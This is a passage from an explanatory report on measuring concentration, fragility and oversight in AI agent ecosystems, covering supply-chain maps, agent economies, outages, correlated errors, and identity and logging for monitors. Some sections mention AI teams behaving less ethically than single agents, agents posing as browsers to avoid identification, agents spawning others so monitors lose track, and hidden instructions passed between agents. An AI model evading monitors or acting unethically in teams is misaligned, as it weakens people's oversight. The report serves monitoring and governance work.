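| Investment | 2,020 | 0.780 | 72.8% | 0.012 | 83.1 |
| Supply of goods and services | 1,705 | 0.831 | 79.2% | 0.025 | 39.7 |
| Computing and hardware | 740 | 0.881 | 85.5% | 0.054 | 18.4 |
| Data | 559 | 0.764 | 71.1% | 0.026 | 38.2 |
| Models | 1,204 | 0.873 | 84.6% | 0.036 | 27.6 |

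Computing and hardware is the most concentrated layer, followed by models. All the HHIs are far below the merger guidelines' threshold of 0.18, but that threshold applies to market shares. These HHIs use shares of documented relationships, so they don't show that the industry is competitive. An investment of billions of dollars counts the same as a small partnership, and a relationship that journalists write about every month counts many times. Microsoft and OpenAI, for example, are linked in all 48 months. Private deals are missing from the data. Cen and colleagues expect that weighting companies by revenue would show higher concentration.

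Starting the search from 36 organisations also affects the result. If every relationship linked one of the 36 to a company outside that group, the 36 would account for half of all the ends of relationships, although they make up only 1% of the companies. The Gini would then be at least 0.49, even if relationships were spread equally among the 36 and equally among the rest. With that equal spread, the HHI would be only about 0.007. The search method could therefore explain much of the high Gini, but less of the HHI.

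Cen and colleagues conclude that concentration is rising even as the number of companies grows, but their evidence is mixed. They report that the Gini, the share of the top 10% and the effective number of companies all trended roughly upwards between December 2022 and June 2026, although the Gini and the top-10% share fell in the first year. But a higher effective number means a lower HHI, so by that measure concentration fell. Many small newcomers could produce this combination by making the list more unequal and increasing the number of companies that make up the top 10%, while the largest companies' individual shares shrink.

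The map also shows possible chokepoints, organisations that connect otherwise separate parts of the industry. Cen and colleagues used an algorithm to group organisations that share many connections into communities, then counted each organisation's partners in other communities. Google had 574, OpenAI 496, Microsoft 459 and NVIDIA 443. Within computing and hardware, NVIDIA had 165, followed by AMD with 48.

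These counts can miss an important supplier with few direct partners. The chip manufacturer TSMC wasn't among the 15 organisations with the most connections, and it had only 27 partners in other communities within the hardware layer. But it came first on SpringRank, a score for how far up the supply chain an organisation sits. The harm from losing TSMC would depend on whether others could replace it, which counts of relationships can't measure.

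The map's main limitation for monitoring agents is that it shows each organisation as a single point, however many agents depend on it. Calculating the HHI by model for a population of agents would require data on how much activity runs on each model.

### A small economy of agents

Researchers can track concentration among agents over time on AITRAP, an experimental platform that launched in October 2026. Its agents extend one another's chains of reasoning and earn credits. The platform has 22 seats for agents, each using a different language model, and the agents had written about 96,000 pieces of reasoning by 26 October. *Mechanism-Implementation Divergence in a Deployed LLM Agent Economy* (Lei and Lei, 2026) reports that the top four seats held 97.2% of the platform's activity score on 19 October but 49.4% on 25 October.

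Most of the share the top four lost went to the next six. The top ten still held at least 92% in every available snapshot after the platform changed its reward rules on 21 October. There is no top-ten figure for 19 October, but it must have been at least 97.2%, because the top four alone held that much. On 25 October, the seats ranked fifth to tenth together held about 43%, and the other 12 held less than 8%. A monitor that tracked only the top-four share would have greatly overestimated how widely activity had spread.

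The results also depend on whether seats or owners are counted and on which quantity is measured. Counting some seats as one owner raises the top-4 share on 25 October from 49.4% to 56.7%. On 22 October, the Gini was 0.58 for activity scores but 0.745 for the number of pieces each seat had written. A seat's score can be very different from what its number of pieces would suggest. On 25 October, one seat had a score of 7,782 from eight pieces, while another had written 3,533 pieces and scored 178.

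It isn't clear why the top-4 share fell. The platform made its tax on earnings milder on 19 October. Two days later it raised the rewards for some kinds of contribution and changed how some agents choose what to do. Lei and Lei acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of these changes. The first author created and runs the platform. Others can't check the headline comparison because the study's data archive contains neither of the two snapshots it is based on.

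### Groups with abilities their members lack

Concentration of capability is harder to measure because capability has no total to divide into shares. For example, two agents that can both translate Greek don't each have half of that ability.

In their work on the patchwork AGI hypothesis, Tomašev and colleagues propose to look for stable groups that routinely solve tasks no member can solve alone. If *T(S)* is the set of tasks that a group *S* can reliably complete, the group's added capability is

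*T(S)* − [*T*(1) ∪ *T*(2) ∪ … ∪ *T*(*n*)],

that is, everything on the group's list that isn't on the list of any of its *n* members. To count as general intelligence, the group would need to solve such tasks in many different domains.

A monitor can't test every possible group, since even 20 agents form more than a million groups. The interaction graph, which maps agents' messages, payments and delegations, can narrow the search. Each week, the monitor would run an algorithm like the one in the supply-chain study to find clusters with many internal links. It could then see which clusters persist. One measure of persistence is the number of agents in both weeks' versions of a cluster, divided by the number in at least one of them. Finally, the monitor would give the same difficult tasks to each persistent cluster and to each of its members alone.

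Researchers have yet to develop most of these methods for agents. Tomašev and colleagues say that existing methods for finding clusters may need to be extended to track what agents can do and how their skills complement one another. A busy cluster isn't necessarily capable, since wallets that pass x402 payments in circles would look like a stable core. A capable group might need to exchange only a few messages.

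What an agent can do alone is also hard to define. In the financial-report example, the coordinating agent might be able to write the whole report if it had the others' tools and enough time. The test would then show that the group has better access to tools rather than a new kind of ability. Human help can also distort the result. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a group of agents might hire human experts for narrow tasks, and a graph of agents alone would leave those people out.

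Agents are also hard to track because an operator can delete and restart them, copy them, or let them create other agents to act for them. If a group replaced all its members with copies every night, its measured persistence would be zero, even though the group worked as before. A monitor would have to recognise the same role under a new name, or rely on an identity system that connects the copies.

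Tomašev and colleagues also note that a better coordinating program could suddenly make an existing network much more capable by assigning tasks to the right agents and tools. Weekly clusters might look the same before and after the change. If capability grows gradually instead, there may be no clear threshold, so they also suggest tracking the trend in what groups can do.

A marketplace operator could build the graph from its own records. For open environments, Reid and colleagues list possible solutions, such as combining data from organisations that volunteer it and statistical methods that work with partial data, but these are at an early stage. Missing data would quickly make groups hard to find. If a random half of all agents took part, and the monitor saw only interactions between participants, it would see about a quarter of the links. The chance that every member of a given group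 of five took part would be about 3%.

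## When is a concentration of power fragile?

A high HHI doesn't show that a concentration is fragile, because the index measures neither how many others depend on the holder nor how quickly they could replace it. Suppose one provider serves 60% of the agents in a market, four rivals serve 10% each, and every rival has enough spare servers to take on half as many agents again. If the largest provider fails, its rivals can absorb 20% of the market between them, which leaves 40% without a service. In general, the rivals can absorb a provider with share *s* if

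*s* ≤ *c*(1 − *s*),

where *c* is their spare capacity as a fraction of what they already serve. With *c* at 0.5, the limit is a third of the market. With *c* at 1.5, the rivals could absorb even the provider with 60%, although the HHI is 0.40 in both cases. Spare capacity also helps only if agents can move. An agent whose memory and login details sit with the failed provider may be stuck until it recovers.

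A hub (a participant that unusually many others depend on) can be dangerous without failing, because somebody may capture it and misuse it while it appears to work normally. A strong position may also become entrenched, because its advantages bring further advantages. The position is then hard to correct, but it may still collapse suddenly.

### Random failures and the loss of hubs

Networks with hubs survive random failures well but break up quickly if they lose the hubs. *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (Albert, Jeong and Barabási) compared two kinds of simulated network, each with 10,000 points and 20,000 links. One kind had randomly placed links, so most points had about four. The other kind grew one point at a time, and new points were more likely to link to points that already had many links. This "preferential attachment" produces a few hubs and leaves most points with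 few links.

They then removed points and measured the average number of steps between those that remained. In the network with hubs, removing a random 5% of points did not change the average, because nearly all points had few links. Removing the 5% with the most links doubled it. In the network with random links, it hardly mattered which points they removed.

The network with hubs broke into pieces once it had lost the most connected 18% of its points. The internet of the time was even more fragile. A map of 6,209 of its component networks broke into pieces after losing the most connected 3% or so. Losing a random 2.5% had no effect on the distances between networks, but losing the most connected 2.5%, about 155 networks, more than tripled them.

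This result is reassuring only about a single moment, when a random failure is unlikely to hit a hub. Over a year, a registry that works 99.9% of the time is still down for nearly nine hours, and all its users lose it at once. Albert and colleagues also measured only whether points stayed connected and how many steps apart they were, not how much traffic each could handle. In an agent ecosystem, the remaining agents may be connected but overloaded.

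### Three AI services down at once

On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages within the same few hours, which Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, called unusual. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* reports that errors began at about 13:23 UTC for Claude, 13:30 for Grok, and 14:43 for ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool Codex.

Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) gives each company's explanation. OpenAI blamed a routing error, which it fixed in 34 minutes, but a second period of errors followed. Anthropic blamed an infrastructure issue without giving details and said the effects had ended by 16:16. SpaceXAI, which develops Grok, reported an outage at its computing centre in Memphis and apologised to its "impacted compute partners".

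SpaceXAI didn't name those partners, but Anthropic may have been one of them. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* describes a data centre in Memphis where SpaceXAI owns the chips and Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to use all the computing capacity. A failure at this one site could therefore have caused two of the three outages. Nobody has confirmed this, and Anthropic also relies on suppliers including Amazon and Google.

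If the explanation is right, an agent that kept Grok as its backup for Claude could have lost both at once. An index that counted the two companies as separate suppliers would not have shown this risk. Suppose two providers are each down 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, both are down together for about 53 minutes a year. If half of each provider's downtime comes from outages at a data centre they share, both are down together for at least 44 hours a year.

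ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on* reports a suggestion on social media that ChatGPT failed because people who had lost access to Grok and Claude switched to it and overloaded it. This would resemble the fictional cloud outage in Schneier's essay, but there is no public evidence that extra traffic triggered the routing error. CircleID points out that separate failures that overlap can disrupt a business as much as a single shared failure.

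### Capture

Backups are of little use when a hub is captured, because the hub keeps running and agents have no reason to switch until somebody notices the problem. The harm depends on how many agents follow the hub, what they let it do, and how long the capture lasts. For example, the exposed key at Moltbook would have let an intruder change what a large number of agents read while the site kept running.

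Like an outside attacker, a marketplace's owner could abuse the marketplace, for example by ranking its own agents first. Reid and colleagues are also concerned that populations of agents could capture shared infrastructure. A monitor with access to everyone's records would be an attractive target too.

Splitting a hub into smaller ones limits the worst case but may not reduce the average harm. Suppose a single registry has a 1% chance of capture each year. If ten independent registries each serve a tenth of the agents and face the same 1% chance, the probability that at least one is captured rises to almost 10%. The expected share of agents affected is 1% either way. Splitting helps if affecting all the agents is much more than ten times as bad as affecting a tenth of them, as it might be for agents that control payments or electricity. Splitting makes matters worse if small registries can't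 afford good security.

### Why more agents may not mean more independence

Agents that share a model can go wrong together even if every hub is working. Suppose *n* agents estimate the value of the same asset. Each agent's error has variance *s*², and any two errors have correlation *r*. The earlier formula for the variance of a sum then gives the variance of their average:

*V* = *s*²[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]/*n*.

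If each agent's error has variance *s*² and any two agents' errors have correlation *r*, the average error of 100 agents has variance 0.01*s*² when *r* is 0 and about 0.31*s*² when *r* is 0.3. If a single agent is typically off by 10%, the average of 100 independent agents is typically off by 1%, while the average of 100 correlated agents is off by about 5.5%. Adding agents can't reduce the variance below *rs*², so the average of even a million correlated agents would be off by about 5.5%. Averaging any number of these correlated agents reduces the variance no more than averaging 1/*r*, or about 3.3, independent agents would.

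Small differences between agents can matter even when they barely change the average choice. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes an experiment in which a group of nine agents could finish all eight jobs only if at least six chose resource A and at least two chose resource B. In some runs, each agent in a group received a different number, which it could use to choose differently from the others. In one set of these runs, total requests for A hardly changed (158 of 216, compared with 160), but the choices within groups became more mixed, and nine of the 24 groups finished every job.

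### A simulation of AI wealth managers

*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) simulated AI agents that manage money for many clients and found that the agents' automatic risk rules were the main cause of market-wide selling. So sharing a model doesn't necessarily make agents sell everything at once.

Each simulated agent forms a view of 20 large US stocks, adjusts its client's portfolio, and then applies any risk rules it has. Half of the agents reduce their holdings when the market becomes too volatile, and 30% halve them after losing more than 15%. Their trades move prices, which can trigger more selling. The agents follow formulas instead of running on language models, but Kohli based the similarity of their views on measurements of real models. The providers' market shares came from chatbot usage, where one provider had 80.5% and the HHI was 0.66.

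The average correlation between two agents' views is

*r* = (1 − *h*)[*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)HHI],

where *h* is the part of the variation that is personal to each client and *ρ* is the part of the rest that all providers have in common. With *h* at 0.4 and *ρ* at 0.48, *r* is about 0.49, so the agents' views are worth about two independent investors, however many clients they serve. Even if no provider had a significant share, the figure would rise only to 3.5.

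#### Crowding and market-wide selling

Kohli's main measure is how far the agents' own trading pushes the market down in the worst 1% of five-day periods. The fall was 0.6% when agents managed 1% of the market, 1.4% at 5% and 2.2% at 15%. The fall did not grow as providers became more concentrated. A shared view mostly leads agents to sell one share and buy another, which causes crowding in particular shares but little net selling, whereas the risk rules make agents sell everything together.

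The evidence that provider concentration itself drives crowding is weaker. On the paper's measure, agents with stronger views distorted the relative prices of shares by 4.5%, compared with 3.3% for agents with weaker views. But replacing the dominant provider with ten equal ones reduced these distortions by only about 5% among agents with stronger views, and had no clear effect among the others. Adding providers made little difference because their views had so much in common.

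Misinformation from a single provider caused a larger fall in the market when that provider served more of the agents. Kohli made one provider's agents too pessimistic for five days and measured the largest resulting fall, which was 1.05% when the provider served 80% of agents, 0.67% at 40% and 0.19% at 10%. When the false information reached every provider, the market fell by about 1.2% to 1.3% regardless of how many providers there were. Having several providers therefore protects against the failure or capture of one of them, but not against a false report that reaches all of them.

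#### The fragility index

Kohli proposes an index that regulators could calculate from public prices and the agents' combined trading. Apart from a scaling factor, it is

*F* = *Yσ*√*q* / (1 − *κ*).

Here *q* is the typical size of the agents' daily net buying or selling as a fraction of market volume, *σ* is the market's daily volatility, and *Y* measures how strongly trading moves prices. The loop gain *κ* is the effect of the agents' trading on prices multiplied by the effect of prices on their trading the next day.

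To test the index, Kohli generated 240 markets with widely varying parameters and used the first half of each market's history to forecast the agents' worst effects in the second half. The table shows how much of the variation each measure predicted in 80 markets that Kohli did not use for fitting.

| Measure | Variation predicted (*R*²) |
|---|---|
| Fragility index | 0.56 |
| Fragility index without the loop gain | 0.56 |
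| Size of agents' net trading | 0.35 |
| Agents' share of the market | 0.23 |
| Correlation between agents' views | 0.12 |
| HHI of model providers | −0.01 |

The HHI did slightly worse than predicting the average every time. The loop gain added nothing, because it was small in nearly all of these markets. The index had an advantage, since its formula comes from the same assumptions about prices as the simulation. Real markets would be a harder test, but agents don't yet manage enough money for us to run it.

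#### Which remedies worked

The most effective remedies kept agents from selling at the same moment. These figures are for agents that manage 5% of the market:

| Remedy | Change in the worst market-wide falls |
|---|---|
| Ten equal providers | 0% (±5) |
| Strong random noise in each agent's views | +12% |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% |
| A cap on agents' trading when it gets heavy | −35% |
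| Different risk-rule settings for different agents | −52% |
| The previous three remedies combined | −63% |

The combination had no measurable cost to clients. The random noise made agents trade far more often and cost clients the equivalent of 2.3% a year.

The best remedy also depended on the rule. When all agents reacted to volatility, giving agents different settings worked best, reducing the worst falls by 65%, compared with 19% for slower trading. When all agents reacted to losses, slower trading reduced the worst falls by 34%, and different settings had no clear effect.

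Kohli also replayed past crises with agents managing 10% of the market. The agents deepened the 2020 crash by 8.6 percentage points. With the combined remedies, they deepened it by about 2.5 points, though this figure is very uncertain. They made the 2008 crash slightly shallower, because they had sold early and started buying again before the market reached its lowest point. The danger in this model is therefore greatest when prices fall fast.

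#### Measuring correlation without pooling client data

A regulator could estimate how independently agents trade without seeing any client's trades. Each platform would rescale its clients' net trades so that they average zero and have a variance of 1, and add them up. If *S* is the total across all *N* clients, the effective number of independent traders is

*N*²/(average of *S*²).

For the earlier example of 10,000 traders with a correlation of 0.01, this gives about 99.

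The platforms can compute the total without revealing their own subtotals. In secure aggregation, for example, each pair of platforms can agree on a random number that one adds to its subtotal and the other subtracts. Every subtotal then looks random, but the random numbers cancel out in the total. The platforms would also add a small amount of noise that doesn't cancel out, so that nobody could work out one client's trades from the published total. With 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting that Kohli tried, the estimate had a median error of 0.2%.

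Using the noisy total to trigger a cap on trading was harder. With 100,000 clients and the same privacy setting, the noise triggered the cap on an extra 23% of days, but with 10 million clients it caused no extra triggers. The method also requires platforms to take part and report honestly, and it can't show which platform is causing a problem.

### Can a stronger agent entrench itself?

A capable agent might earn more money, which its principal could spend on more capability. Only the first step of this loop has direct experimental support. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun et al., 2025) tested language models negotiating the prices of real products, including electronics, vehicles and property. In the main comparison, the strong model was DeepSeek-R1 and the weak ones were GPT-3.5 and two small Qwen models. Compared with negotiations between a strong buyer and a strong seller, weak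 buyers paid 1% to 2% more and weak sellers got sale prices 7% to 14% lower, so the sellers' profits would have fallen by a larger percentage.

A trial with real goods had similar results. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings. In parallel versions of the market, the company randomly assigned some people a smaller model, Haiku 4.5, instead of Opus 4.5. Opus agents sold the same item for $2.68 more and bought it for $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. Telling agents to bargain aggressively had no clear effect.

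Such gaps could matter because companies already delegate some bargaining to AI agents. According to *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), Walmart uses agents from the company Pactum to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers.

The remaining steps are conjecture. The agent's principal would have to keep the extra money and spend it on capability, and the resulting improvements would have to outpace those of rivals. Suppose the income from one unit of lead buys *b* more units each year, while a fraction *d* of the lead disappears as rivals catch up. The lead is then multiplied by 1 + *b* − *d* each year, so it grows only if *b* is greater than *d*. Nobody has measured either number for agents.

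The loop may well be weak, since most principals can rent the same models. Overpaying by 2% for a $30,000 car costs $600, probably far more than running a better model for one negotiation, so the weaker side could close the gap cheaply if it noticed. But it may not notice. In Anthropic's trial, people rated deals by Opus and Haiku, the weaker model, as equally fair. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. A wealthy principal might also buy things that others can't rent, such as exclusive data.

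Reputation could entrench an agent in a similar way, since good ratings bring in customers, who leave more ratings. Suppose two agents have 60 and 40 good ratings. If customers choose in proportion to ratings, the leader wins 60% of new customers on average, so its lead tends to persist but not grow. If they choose in proportion to the square of the ratings, the leader wins 69%, and one agent eventually takes almost the whole market. A monitor could check whether the leader's share of new customers is larger than its share of past ratings, although a leader that is improving would produce the same pattern.

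Agents followed popularity counts in the song and head-start experiments, which makes the first step plausible. It is also conjecture that the full reputation loop operates among deployed agents. If it does, a better newcomer might never get enough customers to show that it is better.

Even an entrenched agent could lose its position suddenly. An agent keeps its ratings when its owner replaces the underlying model, so those ratings may be poor evidence of how well the new version works. If the new version starts to fail, buyer agents could all leave at once. Years of dominance may have left the agent's rivals small, with too little spare capacity to serve those buyers.

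### The case for some concentration

Concentration can make oversight easier. A regulator can inspect five providers more thoroughly than 5,000, and a large provider can repair a flaw for all its users at once. When one organisation runs every agent, as in what Reid and colleagues call singular governance, it can also stop them all.

A single agent may also serve a group better than many separate ones. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent acting for everyone with teams in which each user had their own agent, across 77 scenarios. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. A single Claude Opus 5 agent achieved 64% of the best possible value, while a team of Opus 5 agents achieved 30% when they could message one another and 7% when they couldn't.

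Large teams often failed because most agents did nothing. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of 16. In another setting, agents arranged group meals and bookings. Users' special requests were nearly always sent to the agent that finalised the order, but that agent had the message in its context only 47% to 67% of the time when it finalised.

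A single agent on each task may also behave better than a team. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams with single models on 12 tasks. The teams behaved less ethically, even though developers had trained each model to follow ethical rules.

Better rules removed much of the single agent's advantage. In a clinic that had to fit urgent patients into a full calendar, teams running on Opus 5 succeeded 70.5% of the time, compared with 84.3% for the single agent. The teams' success rate rose to 95.3% after Paliskara and colleagues told every agent to insist on a same-day visit, act on information from relatives and book before ending the call. For the group bookings, a check that blocked the final order until the agent had read its messages fixed 73% of the failed Opus 5 runs, compared with 46% when the researchers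 ran them again without the check. In the computing-budget setting, adding a team leader told to favour valuable jobs let teams of four and eight beat the single agent, but not teams of 16.

These experiments support having one coordinator, or clear common rules, for each shared resource, but they provide no evidence for putting one company in charge of many resources. A coordinator for a single clinic's calendar can prevent most clashes there, and if it fails or someone takes control of it, the damage is largely limited to that clinic.

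## What data would a monitor need, and who holds it?

A monitor could calculate most of the measures described so far from one kind of record, made each time an agent acts, with these fields: the agent, its principal, the model, the tool, any other parties, the time and the result. For example, an insurer's agent, running on a particular model version, calls a data company's weather tool at 14:02:07, pays 32 cents and receives a forecast. A company can keep such records for its own agents. But when agents with different owners interact, different organisations hold different parts of the record, and on the open internet nobody can combine them.

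### The minimum record

| Field | What a monitor can't do without it |
|---|---|
| Agent | Measure correlation or transfer entropy between agents, or tell one busy agent from many quiet ones |
| Principal | Calculate the HHI by owner, or spot operators that trade with themselves |
| Model | Calculate the HHI by model, and so estimate how far agents will err together |
| Tool | Find the tools that many agents depend on, or trace the spread of a tampered one |
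| Counterparty | Draw the interaction graph, find chokepoints or look for stable groups |
| Time | Estimate the loop gain, the speed of recovery or the direction of influence |
| Result | Tell a harmful loop from a useful one, or calculate shares of sales and payments |

Not every measure needs all seven fields. Estimating the loop gain, for instance, requires only times. But counting agents without knowing their principals can be misleading, since many agents may share one owner. Moltbook's 1.5 million agents had only 17,000 owners.

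If each of the seven fields is present in 90% of records, and the gaps are independent, only 48% of records are complete. Mismatched clocks can also make events appear out of order. If one company's clock runs half a second ahead of another's, an agent that reacts within a tenth of a second can appear to have acted before the event that triggered it.

The minimum record leaves out the text of agents' messages, so it can't show hidden instructions passing from agent to agent. Reid and colleagues describe a partial substitute called taint tracing. Each piece of data gets a tag naming its origin when it enters the system and keeps that tag through every handoff. Investigators can then trace a bad instruction to its source.

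### Identifiers, real-time monitoring and logs

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) assesses three ways to collect this kind of information. One is an **agent identifier**, a mark on an agent's output showing that an agent was involved, and possibly which one. It can be a line of text in a web request's header or a watermark on an image. Whoever designs the identifier has to decide which outputs carry it, who can see it and how specific it is.

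An identifier can also link to a card that describes the underlying system, the agent's tools and permissions, and the people responsible for it. A2A's agent cards are narrower and mainly advertise what an agent can do. If a regulator receives complaints about a financial scam, it could match the identifier on the transactions to a card. It could then ask the deployer, the company that runs the agent for its user, to investigate or shut the agent down.

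**Real-time monitoring** means software checks an agent's activity as it happens and flags or blocks anything that breaks a rule, such as a spending cap. It doesn't require anyone to store the activity, which is important to business customers who pay for a service that keeps no logs. The software can also combine information from many agents. A single agent moving money quickly may be harmless, but thousands doing so at once could overload a bank. Because the software has to flag or block activity immediately, it can't catch harm that becomes apparent only later.

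**Activity logs** preserve some of an agent's inputs and outputs for later analysis. The deployer's log shows how one agent used various tools, while a tool provider's log shows how many agents used its tool. Slow harms may require keeping logs long after an agent has stopped, because its user may start another with the same memory. A monitor relying on logs can also lose track of agents that create other agents. Chan and colleagues wrote that there were no methods for determining when this had happened.

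These measures are easiest for deployers, who already see everything their agents receive and produce. For agents that people run themselves, Chan and colleagues suggest relying on the services those agents need. A bank could turn away agents without an identifier, and a cloud company could ask its largest customers to show that they keep logs. An agent might still get around the bank's rule by using the bank's website as a person would.

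Logs from different organisations are of limited use unless somebody can join them. Reid and colleagues propose a shared identity system, a log that reveals any tampering, and a cryptographic signature from each organisation on its own part of the record. The signature proves only that the organisation vouched for the record, not that the action took place. Signing still makes it harder for an organisation to change its account after an accident.

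### What was in use by late 2026

Programs that visit websites traditionally name themselves in a line of text called the User-Agent, which any other program can copy. Web Bot Auth replaces the sender's word with a cryptographic signature, as *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) describes. The protocol is still a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out how it works:

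1. The agent's provider creates a pair of keys, keeps the private one and publishes the public one at a web address.
2. Each request carries that address, an expiry time and a signature made with the private key.
3. The website fetches the public key and checks the signature.
4. If it is valid, the website can use the address as a name for the sender, and log, limit or block it.

A valid signature proves that someone with a key published at a particular address signed the request. It doesn't show who operates the agent, whether it is safe or whether anyone authorised the request. A provider can also abandon one address and start again under another. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) adds that an ordinary script can use an agent's authenticated identity, so the signature doesn't show that a language model is involved either.

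Signing is optional, and adoption was patchy. *The age of agents*, from Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects web traffic, lists ChatGPT agent, Goose, Browserbase and Anchor Browser as the first agents the company recognised by signature. Meta began signing some requests from its Muse agent around 12 October 2026, but few of the agent's requests carried a signature by the end of the month, according to *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026).

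Some websites refuse agents that identify themselves without proof. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (Chen, Chen and Karray, 2026) tested popular websites with requests that differed only in the User-Agent. When the request named ChatGPT's page fetcher, 21% of sites refused it and 5% served a different page. Only 0.5% refused a request that named Firefox. A genuine Claude fetcher, sending from an internet address that Anthropic publishes, received 77% of the pages that sites had refused to the researchers' imitation of it.

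Proving its identity helps an agent, but one that can't do so does better by posing as a browser. A monitor that counted only declared agents would miss the ones posing as browsers. It would also miss agents that work inside a person's own browser. Loosemore (2026) warns in *Know Your Agent* that these may be indistinguishable from the customer.

#### The missing principal

Even a signed request usually doesn't show whom the agent is acting for. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes how servers receive requests from an intermediary instead of the user. One remedy is a hashed user ID, a code that stands for a single account. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) reports that this ID lets a website act against one user of a shared agent without blocking the rest.

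A monitor could also use such a code to tell whether a thousand requests came from one user or a thousand. But if every website received the same code for a user, anyone with access to several sites' logs could follow that user around the web. If each website received a different code, a monitor couldn't recognise the same user on two sites.

A fuller solution is a verifiable credential, a digital statement that an issuer signs and others can check, such as "this agent acts for company X". The technical standards are mature, but Reid and colleagues found no widely trusted issuer for agents. Websites once had a similar problem with security certificates, which the non-profit Let's Encrypt largely solved by issuing them free and automatically, but nobody has built an equivalent for agents.

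Cancelling a credential is also hard without a central provider that can notify everyone who might check it. Current decentralised systems instead make credentials expire quickly, which is awkward for agents that run for months.

A company can register the agents it knows about, as Cloudflare does through its verified bots programme, and a commercial platform can issue identities to its own agents. Agents that people host themselves have no comparable issuer. Standards for delegation are also at an early stage. Flanagan (2026) reports in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that the IETF's 127th meeting included an exploratory session on tracing delegation between agents.

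#### Payments

Payment systems record amounts and times well, but they don't reliably show who is behind an agent. The x402 ledger contains the payer's and payee's wallets and the amount and time of every payment, but not the principal or the model. A card network can identify the account holder and the merchant, but to separate agents' purchases from people's, it would need whoever runs the agent to mark them. Cloudflare announced wallets for agents on 4 August 2026, but *Cloudflare Gives AI Agents Wallets That Pay For What They Access* (Manic, 2026) describes the accompanying identity as optional.

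### What public tool listings can show

An outsider can learn a lot from the tools that developers publish for agents. For *How are AI agents used?*, Merlin Stein of the UK AI Security Institute searched GitHub and the tool registry Smithery for MCP servers. Of 73,338 candidates, 19,388 were real servers with clearly described tools, and together they offered 177,436 tools.

The language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 sorted the tools by whether they read data, analyse it or change something, and by the kind of work they support. Human checkers agreed with 81% of the first set of labels. Stein then added monthly download counts for the 3,854 servers that had them.

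The number of public tools grew from about 4,900 in January 2025 to 177,000 in February 2026. Tools that change something, such as those that edit files or send emails, rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Software and IT servers accounted for 90% of downloads. On the larger of the two download sites, the top 1% of servers (13 in all) accounted for 79% of downloads, so a flaw in one of them could reach many agents.

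Agents increasingly help build these tools. The share of new servers with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. These signs, all from a project's first month, included a coding agent listed as co-author, a settings file for one, and a mention of one in the project's history.

This method misses AI help that leaves no trace. In a check of 197 projects, it flagged only 24 of the 85 whose documentation a commercial detector classified as AI-written. Some of the rise may also be due to developers labelling AI help more often.

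Tool listings can give early notice of what agents will be able to do. An unofficial tool for Google Calendar appeared in December 2024, months before Anthropic and OpenAI added their own. But a listing doesn't show who uses a tool, which model they use it with, or what results. Download counts don't show how often agents call a tool, and they leave out tools that run on a remote server.

An agent could use a general tool, such as one that controls a web browser, for almost anything. General tools made up half of downloads by the end of the period, up from 41%. If agents start making private tools whenever they need them, the method will stop working altogether.

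#### Indicators for agent payments

The study, part of a collaboration with the Bank of England, uses payments as a test case. The number of servers with payment tools rose 34-fold, from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. The number of public tools of all kinds grew 36-fold over the same period, so these figures aren't evidence that payment tools were spreading unusually fast.

For closer monitoring, the study proposes tracking:

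- agents' share of all transactions
- how concentrated their transactions are in particular market segments or periods
- patterns of correlation
- early signs of stress in payment systems or markets that are attributable to agents

Tool listings aren't enough to measure any of these. To measure agents' share, a monitor has to recognise their payments and remove those that operators make to themselves. To measure concentration by owner, it has to know which principal each agent acts for, and to measure correlation, it needs a history for each agent. Attributing stress to agents is harder still, because it requires an estimate of what would have happened without them.

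### Who can see what

| Field | Company with its own agents | Marketplace operator | Outsider on the open internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Every agent | Every account on the marketplace | A declared name, sometimes signed |
| Principal | Known | The account holder | Usually hidden |
| Model | Known | Only if members disclose it | Usually hidden |
| Tool | Every call | Calls made through the marketplace | Public listings, but few calls |
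| Counterparty | Fully known only inside the company | Both sides of each trade | Visible on some public ledgers and sites |
| Time | Every action | Every trade | Public events only |
| Result | Most outcomes | The trade, but often not what follows | Rarely visible |

The marketplace operator has the best view of interactions between owners. A company may know everything about its own agents and still not notice that they are part of a wider price spiral. The operator could detect the spiral and could require companies to share data and report incidents as a condition of membership.

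Some companies that aren't marketplaces can also observe agents belonging to many owners. An AI company that runs agents for its customers knows which model each agent uses and which tools it calls, but it can't see agents on a rival's service. Cloudflare sees requests to its customers' websites, and in April 2026 it began publishing figures on the adoption of agent standards (Cloudflare, 2026).

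Cloudflare's figure for non-human traffic includes programs that merely copy pages, as well as agents. *Content Independence Day, one year on* reports that more than half of internet traffic is now non-human and presents this as a milestone for agents. In June 2026, however, 52% of the requests from crawlers whose purpose Cloudflare could identify were for AI training.

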